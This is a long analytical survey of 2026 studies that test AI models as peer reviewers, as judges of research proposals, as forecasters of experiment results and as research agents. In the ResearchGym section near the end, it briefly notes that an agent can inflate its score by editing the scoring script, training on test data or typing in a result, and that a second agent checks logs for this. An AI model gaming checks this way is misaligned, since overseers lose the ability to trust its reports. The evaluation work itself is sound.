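A known-error test measures a reviewer's ability to detect errors separately from its other reviewing skills. Because the test has an answer key, the reviewer's score does not depend on agreeing with human reviewers, who often disagree with each other. Researchers can also vary the type and severity of the errors while leaving the rest of the paper unchanged.

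The need for an answer key also limits what the test can cover. Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions about novelty, significance, missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate, because they rarely have a clear right answer. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to tell whether a paper was worth publishing. Expert ratings of complete reviews can cover these questions, but they reintroduce disagreement between raters.

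FLAWS also excludes errors that a reader cannot detect from the paper alone, such as the overstated gains that only a re-test revealed in Dang and Ngo's paper. Missing information is easier to include in a test, but models are poor at noticing it. Models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made the test harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. One of these deletions removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement, a reader cannot rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

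The choice of errors also affects the overall score. Litvak listed 62 categories of error and sampled evenly across them, but some may be far more common than others in real papers. To correct for this, he considers using an AI reviewer to count errors in real papers, then scaling up the counts for the types it tends to miss. If it catches 10% of one type, each error of that type it finds would count as ten. The method fails for any type the reviewer never catches, because the count would stay at zero.

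## Expert comparisons of AI and human reviews, and AI reviewers in use

Researchers who want to know whether an AI reviewer can judge a paper's originality or importance have to assess its complete reviews. The easiest way is to measure how closely its verdicts match those of human reviewers, but this is a weak measure because human verdicts are inconsistent, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, and because it ignores the reasons behind them. Two reviewers may both score a paper 4 out of 10, one because the control group is unsuitable and the other because the figures are hard to read. Their scores match exactly, even though only the first reviewer has given a reason to redo the experiment.

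AI verdicts also depend heavily on the model. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles published in 2026 by *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another for all of them. Some of the harsh verdicts may have been fair, since published papers can be unsound. But a reviewer that gives every paper the same verdict does not help an editor choose between them, even if its comments are useful.

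### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim and colleagues therefore used criticism-level rating, in which experts grade each criticism in a review separately. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, covering the physical, biological and health sciences. For each paper, the journal had released the human reviews and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers.

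The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the manuscript, supplementary files and any submitted code. They could also run programs and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields, on three criteria:

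- Correctness: the problem exists in the paper, and the reviewer states it clearly.
- Significance: fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper (2 points), would help only marginally, like correcting a typo (1), or is not worth mentioning (0). Only correct criticisms received this rating.
- Evidence: the reviewer gives enough support for the point. Only correct criticisms with at least 1 point for significance received this rating.

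The last column of the table shows the composite result, which is the share of criticisms that were correct, earned 2 points for significance and had enough evidence. The two human rows show the results for the best and worst human review of each paper, as picked by the scientists.

| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence (%) | Composite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
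| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human on the composite because its correct criticisms were more often important. About 14% of its criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% of the human's. Claude and Gemini also scored higher than the top-rated human, but their leads were smaller and could be due to chance.

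The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers on this measure. A reviewer limited to five will choose the most serious problems, while the human reviewers, who averaged 8.8 criticisms each, could also list small ones. Kim and colleagues consider the limit stricter for AI. It does restrict how much a review can cover, but it doesn't make it harder for a large share of the criticisms to be important. In absolute numbers, the top-rated humans were ahead, with criticisms that met all three standards in 544 ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2.

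The scientists' overall judgements were also less favourable to AI than the composite. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, Claude's in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%. They judged each model's review at least as good as the lowest-rated human's in most cases.

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because most criticisms were correct, which made chance agreement high. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.82. On significance, the scientists agreed only 60% of the time, and kappa and AC1 were both much lower than 0.82. The AI reviewers' advantage is therefore largest on the criterion that experts agree on least. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, since they had to compare the AI reviewers with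 the humans, so their attitudes to AI may have influenced the ratings.

### How much AI reviewers repeat each other

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had said. The scientists judged 82% of these criticisms correct. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than those a human had also made.

To measure how much reviewers overlap, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. They checked GPT-5.4's judgments against 164 pairs labelled by people, then used it to decide whether the two criticisms in each pair made the same point about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

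Some of this difference comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and agree on all of them, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they each make nine and fully agree, only 9 of 81 match, or 11%. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, so their figure would be higher even with the same level of agreement. But length is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, and the scientists often complained that the AI reviews were redundant.

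An editor who replaces one human reviewer with an AI reviewer loses little variety, because a single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human's points, about as many as another human did. Replacing the whole panel would lose more. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human had criticised, but they often objected to something else there and made only 46% of the human criticisms.

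### What the scientists complained about

Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers from the scientists' written comments. Five of these account for 189 of the 260 comments about weaknesses.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Making excessive or out-of-scope demands | 46 |
| Calling something missing when the paper includes it | 37 |
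| Repeating the other AI reviewers | 28 |
| Being vague or wordy, with no clear request | 24 |

The most common weakness is hard to spot without knowing the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. The criticism was reasonable by the general standards of open science, so a rater from another field might have given it full marks.

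Other mistakes came from poor reading. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer working through many files has to summarise what it has read to save space, and loses details it needs later.

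The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and methods, and also for reading code. In a quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation and the published algorithm did not clearly describe the same calculation, and it used the code to show why the difference mattered. The expert admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long, so the AI reviewers' advantage here comes from effort as much as from skill.

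### Later models on PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, an automatic version that uses 78 papers and an AI judge. It measures a model's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that the judge considers correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the model also makes.

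| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 |

Newer models did not do better than older ones from the same company. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 because it made fewer criticisms and so matched fewer of the human ones. When Kim and colleagues raised its limit from five criticisms to 15, its recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 score to 58.6%, with no loss of precision. The ranking therefore depends partly on the limit, which has little to do with reviewing skill.

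Kim and colleagues see the low scores as a sign that AI reviewers have much room to improve, but low recall does not show that a model reviews worse than a person. To reach full recall, a model must raise every good point in several people's reviews, and human reviewers rarely raise the same points as each other.

The precision scores are probably too high. The scientists gave full marks to 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, but the AI judge approved 89%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 53% and 75%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro they were 50% and 53%. In a separate check, the AI judge agreed with individual scientists about as often as they agreed with each other, so high agreement on single ratings did not prevent a large difference in the totals. An AI judge can also change the models' ranking if it overrates some models more than others.

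### Paid experts against Claude

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report a much larger advantage for AI. They wanted to compare AI with human reviewers working under good conditions, so they used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Seventy-four authors answered a survey about the reviews they had received, and 88% of them called the quality high or very high.

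The study covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, first with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, then with web search and instructions written for an AI model.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which King and Worthington chose because it comes from a different company. It compared each human review with an AI review, both overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was chosen both times. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won 87% to 100% of comparisons, overall and in every area. In the overall comparison with the web-enabled reviews, GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review in 132 of 134 pairs,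 and in the other two its choice depended on the order.

Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing who had written them, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that a check for false claims found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the human reviews (15.9%).

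This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but the two studies define errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. By that definition, the complaint about the missing air pollution correction would count as wrong, but the complaint about the CERN data would not, because the manuscript does not explain what physicists normally publish. King and Worthington also included all the human reviewers in their comparison, and Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers made fewer errors than the lowest-rated humans, although those differences could be due to chance.

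### Objections to the Harvard study

Li objects that AI models make similar judgments, so one model may prefer another's reviews for reasons that human readers do not share. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this objection by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, comparing reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both checks. These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was responding only to polish or length, but they do not rule out that the two models weigh problems similarly. If both give more weight to open data than particle physicists do, GPT-5.5 will still prefer Claude's criticisms after the rewriting.

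The editors' judgements are of limited help here. Li points out that the editors did not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would, so they could not properly assess the scientific depth of the reviews. According to EconoTimes, they had not read the manuscripts at all. They could tell which review was clearer, more detailed and more constructive, but a confident criticism of something the paper had already dealt with would look as good to them as a valid one. King and Worthington come closest to addressing this with a check in which GPT-5.5 received the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. But the judge in that check was again an AI, so none of the comparisons of whole reviews used a human expert who had read the paper.

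Erz (2026) lists further criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A language model generated the categories for comparing the reviews, and nobody measured whether people would have applied them the same way. The editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington say they included purely qualitative work. Erz still accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them to check his own drafts.

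The study is good evidence that Claude can write more thorough and more readable advice than well-paid experts, with fewer claims that the manuscript contradicts. It is weaker evidence that Claude's advice is scientifically better. King and Worthington did not measure whether following the advice improved authors' papers.

### Studies that favoured human reviewers

Other comparisons from 2026 favoured human reviewers. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* by Rajakumar and colleagues, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. Li describes a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Zancanaro and colleagues, however, had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The editors did not know which reviews came from AI, and rated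 those from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

Human and AI reviews also emphasise different things. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) classified the weaknesses and questions in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Human reviewers more often questioned how a paper framed its contribution and suggested how to revise it. AI reviewers more often asked for explanations, connected different parts of a paper and set out their arguments formally. Telling the model to think like an expert narrowed some of these differences, but mainly made its reviews draw even more connections and argue even more. Judges may therefore prefer the AI review if they value explicit reasoning and the human one if they want to know whether the contribution matters.

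### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The judges in these comparisons had nothing at stake, but the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tested AI reviews while they were deciding which papers to accept. Submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the reviewing committee had nearly tripled to over 28,000 people. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of this unpaid work falls to early-career researchers who are already overworked.

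Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and it did not replace a human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

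Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate the reviews and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the average for AI reviews minus the average for human reviews on eight of the nine criteria.

| Statement about the review | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
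| Raises points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | +0.38 |
| Contains technical errors | +0.22 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

The last three are faults, so AI reviews did worse on those. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Similarly, in a known-error test, the same system found 76% of inserted errors of correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance, the lowest rate among the test's five categories.

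The survey is large, but the respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Before the conference, 58% of them already expected the AI reviews to be useful. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because human reviews can come with a low score and the AI reviews had no scores. Authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough, so resentment at being rejected does not explain the whole result.

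Committee members were divided about what the AI reviews added. About 47% said the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The pilot shows that a conference can produce AI reviews that many people find useful, but it does not show whether the reviews improved decisions, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group.

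### A randomised trial of AI feedback to reviewers

The ICLR 2025 study did have a comparison group, but its AI system reviewed the reviews rather than the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) tested whether AI feedback would make human reviewers' comments more useful. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It used several copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some to write suggestions and others to remove inaccurate or petty ones. It was not allowed to suggest new criticisms.

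For example, one reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table of Llama 2 results, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers could ignore the feedback. Only they and the conference's programme chairs could see it, and it played no part in decisions to accept or reject papers. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions.

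Two AI researchers compared 100 of the updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89 times. This result overstates the average benefit, because the sample contained only reviews by people who had adopted most of the suggestions. Updated reviews were also about 80 words longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated reviews more highly for being long.

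Random selection makes the effects on later stages more convincing. Authors' replies to reviewers selected for feedback were 6% longer, and those reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence that AI feedback led reviewers to revise their comments and discuss the papers at greater length. It did not measure whether reviewers became better at finding errors or recognising good papers.

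### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different models. The conference trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, while King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8. The choice of judge seems to matter at least as much. An AI judge preferred the AI review almost every time, and editors who had not read the papers preferred it in 87% of cases. Scientists who knew the subfield thought the best of three AI reviewers matched the top human about half the time. The more a judge knew about the paper and its field, the smaller AI's advantage was. The studies differ in many other ways, but this pattern fits the scientists' main complaint, since only someone who knows the field can tell that a reasonable-sounding demand is out of place.

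The studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers' criticisms were more significant than human ones, while respondents at AAAI-26 said that AI reviewers dwelt on minor issues. These findings can both be true, because the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study could make only five criticisms, while those at AAAI-26 had no such limit. Respondents often complained that the AAAI-26 reviews were too long. AI reviewers may be able to pick out serious problems when the number of criticisms is limited, but otherwise list them among many minor ones.

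A review that lists ten fixable problems can help an author even if it misjudges the paper's importance, but an editor deciding whether to publish needs an accurate judgement of that importance. Turner thinks King and Worthington's results support using AI to help authors improve their papers, but would leave the decision about what a field should read to an accountable person.

Finally, a bad criticism does more harm when authors have to answer it. Li has seen an AI review with more than 30 points. If 14% of them were incorrect, as with GPT-5.2 in Kim and colleagues' study, the authors would have to rebut about four incorrect criticisms and answer many others that hardly mattered. Readers comparing reviews in an experiment can skip such points, and authors at AAAI-26 did not have to reply to the AI review point by point. Li concluded at the end of October 2026 that no study had yet tested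 how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle. Such a study could replace one human review with an AI review for a random selection of papers, require authors to answer it, and have experts compare the final papers and decisions with those in a control group.

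## Tests of judging research proposals and predicting results

Journal and conference reviewers judge finished work, but funders and supervisors have to decide from a proposal whether a project deserves months of someone's time. Researchers make the same decision about their own ideas, so this kind of reviewing is also part of producing research. It depends on research judgement, and an AI system without that judgement could run every experiment correctly and still waste its budget on projects that weren't worth doing.

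Research judgement is hard to measure because nobody knows the result of a proposed project until someone runs it. Even then, the result shows only part of whether the project was a good choice, since a failed project may have been worth trying and a successful one may have been less valuable than the project it displaced. Some researchers therefore test whether a model prefers the same plans as experts. Others ask a narrower question that they can check, such as which of two methods will score higher.

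### How TASTE turned opinions into a test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, such as what research would help if defences that score well on benchmarks keep failing in real use. For each of the final 45 questions, Opus 4.6 drafted 80 new proposals, and several rounds of mostly automatic filtering left three.

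Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time, experienced researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. Because the two pairs did not confer with each other, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

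Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all revised preferences. But agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Agreement was lower for strongly confident preferences without discussion (59%) and for the averaged initial scores of two discussion partners (57%), so discussion probably contributed to the increase.

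In the last step, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart. They allowed comparisons between proposals for different questions and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Because the pairs were chosen for their clear differences in score, that figure is weak evidence of how often safety researchers agree on proposals in general. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences used as correct answers.

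The recorded discussions help explain why agreement started so low. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about factual questions that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which an experiment would not resolve.

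### What the models' scores do and don't establish

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models with the researchers' scoring guide in view. The table shows six of them. The overall score combines results from tests that showed the motivating question and tests that hid it. The last two columns include only the tests that showed it.

| Model | All 92 pairs (%) | Different questions, 74 pairs (%) | Same question, 18 pairs (%) |
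|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 60 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 47 | 22 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on agentic benchmarks, which test long tasks carried out with tools, but they scored about the same as guessing here. It is tempting to conclude that they can do research but cannot judge it. The test is too small for that. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 60% is roughly

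$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx \pm 0.10$$

or ten percentage points either way. Fable 5's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and Opus 5's from 41% to 61%. These ranges overlap so much that the test cannot rank the two models, and it cannot show whether newer models are improving. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the pairs as independent and some proposals appear in ten of them.

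Even Fable 5's lead over chance is doubtful. If 19 models guessed independently, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, and rose by as much when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that it was not just lucky. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers' 77% is harder to explain by chance.

Scores also depended on the wording of the task. The main results come from asking a model to predict a particular researcher's scores. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own judgement instead, Opus 5 scored 62% and Fable 5 still scored 60%.

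Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals for different questions, which suggests that its judgement is better than its overall score indicates. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, against the scoring guide's instructions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. But it also lowered Fable 5's score on the different-question pairs from 69% to 61%, so 69% is its highest result and not the best estimate of its judgement.

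### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Tests with an answer key avoid the problem of disagreement among experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of methods that a single AI paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. People or models read a description of both methods, without the results, and predicted which had won on more benchmarks. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs was published after the models' training data ended.

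Untuned models, including OpenAI's o3, scored around 50%. A prediction counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, which together scored 77%. This system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to pick the newer idea. That shortcut would often have worked, because new methods usually beat old ones in the papers that introduce them.

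Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could easily be chance. The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, and counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raised their accuracy to 60%. The result is stronger evidence that people find the task hard than that AI is better at it.

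On average, an expert's prediction matched the majority of the five experts 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between conference committees. But each expert's own prediction counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more than chance about which ideas would work, and that agreement did not help them predict correctly.

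Wen and colleagues' trained system scored 63.6% on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, where it could not rely on memory. It scored 77% on published work, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to how it would do on new proposals. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same approach on 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training on past results, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%. GPT-5, which is much larger but had no such training, scored 61.1%. As with grading proofs, a model can learn to judge from examples without becoming a stronger researcher.

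### Predicting how an experiment will come out

A researcher choosing between experiments also wants to know how large an effect to expect. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict this. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working machine learning programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change.

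Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real changes ($R^2 = 0.49$). Under simple statistical assumptions, always running the idea that a model ranks highest captures $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models. All five underestimated large changes.

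These forecasts are already good enough to help decide which ideas to test first. But including changes meant to make results worse probably made the direction of the effect easier to predict than in ordinary research, where every idea is supposed to help. Bansal and colleagues did not test people on the same ideas.

Results in laboratory science have proved harder to predict. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave research agents descriptions of real experiments and asked them to rank the experiments by their measured results. The agents had up to eight hours, web access and a graphics processor. One task was to rank 13 chemical reactions by yield, where the reactions differed only in one additive. On 100 public tasks, the best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues chose many of these tasks partly for their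 difficulty, so the scores are probably lower than on typical experiments. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 agent set-ups did significantly better than guessing, so they were not just finding or remembering answers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically ran almost five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one, but was no more accurate. In runs that went wrong, agents often calculated something convenient that had little effect on the measured result.

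How well models predict results compared with people varies by field. On the natural science questions in *SciPredict* (2026), models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and its predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters. Training on human writing may help models predict how people answer surveys.

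Forecasting whole scientific advances is harder to test fairly. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific events. GPT-5.4 picked the correct method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time, but was right only 49% of the time about whether a described advance would happen. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure of foresight, but the questions may be part of the problem, because GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on events from before its training data ended, and the false statements were altered versions of real findings.

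### Agreement with experts and agreement with results

TASTE rewards a model for agreeing with a few researchers, whether or not they are right. If the researchers underrate a promising technique, a model that rates it accurately loses marks. Grading Tu and colleagues' agents by consensus would have overrated them. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, partly because the agents relied on the same simple rules of thumb.

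Other tests that compare models' choices with those of humans have the same weakness. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models often chose a different next step from the one a paper's authors recommended. That could reflect poor judgement, or the authors may have recommended what suited their own plans. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals matched the fields' topics and methods but rarely their concrete approaches. Researchers can overlook a good idea, so this alone proves little. But experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that most were not missed opportunities.

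Forecasting tests have a different weakness, because an experiment can be easy to predict but not worth running. *rTaste* (2026) addresses this with a test in which agents propose small experiments and forecast the results. A good experiment is one whose outcome is not obvious beforehand but which the agent still predicts well enough to act on. Whether the outcome is important remains a matter of opinion.

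Another kind of test lets the model act on its judgement. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts worked on fixed research problems, choosing experiments and learning from the results. *TasteVal* measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is compatible with the low scores on TASTE, partly because Opus 5.5 is newer and partly because the tasks differ. In *TasteVal*, someone else had chosen the problem and the model could correct its next guess after each experiment, while a model judging a proposal gets no such help.

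Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, applies hindsight to less tidy work, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour. Models saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and the later Mythos Preview won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the figures track progress between models but do not show that either has better judgement than researchers. The results are also limited because an AI did the judging and nobody ran the suggested steps.

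Researchers could in principle create an answer key for Baig and colleagues' 50 proposals in TASTE by carrying them out. At the fellowship's usual scale of two people for four months per proposal, this would take about 33 years of one person's work. The results would settle many disagreements about whether a technique works, but researchers could still disagree about which results mattered most for safety.

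## Tests of producing research that are scored automatically

A model that can pick a promising plan may still be unable to carry it out. Researchers can test this directly by giving a research agent a task, a computer and a budget, then scoring what it produces. Scoring with a program makes the test easy to repeat on each new model and removes disagreement between raters. But automatic scoring requires a fixed measure of success, which many research questions lack.

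### What people have to fix in advance

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turns five papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 into tests of this kind. It removes each paper's new method from the code but keeps the data, the baselines (older methods) and the scoring scripts. The agent has to think of its own method, implement it and improve on the baselines.

One task concerns tokenisation, the splitting of text into the units that a language model reads. The agent receives materials science texts, working baselines and a table of results with blanks for its own method. It has 12 hours and $10 of model use to raise the scores on 12 sub-tasks. To check the set-ups, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the missing methods back and confirmed that their scores roughly matched the published ones.

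Few papers are suitable for these tests. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 and used GPT-5 and a set of filters to drop surveys, theory, work without public code or data, and anything that needed a large computer. That left 90, from which they chose five by hand. By the time an agent starts work, people have chosen the question, the data, the measure of success and the budget, and they know that the question has a good answer because the original paper reports one.

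An agent can raise its score without doing the research, for example by editing the scoring script, training on the test data or typing in a result. In ResearchGym, a second agent therefore inspects the logs and changed files after each run.

An agent based on GPT-5 beat the baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the method from the original paper, which ICML had selected for a prominent presentation. Someone who saw only the best run would have badly overestimated the agent's reliability.

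The choice of scale also affects how good a result looks. ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the authors' score. Another option is to ask how much of the authors' improvement the agent achieved:

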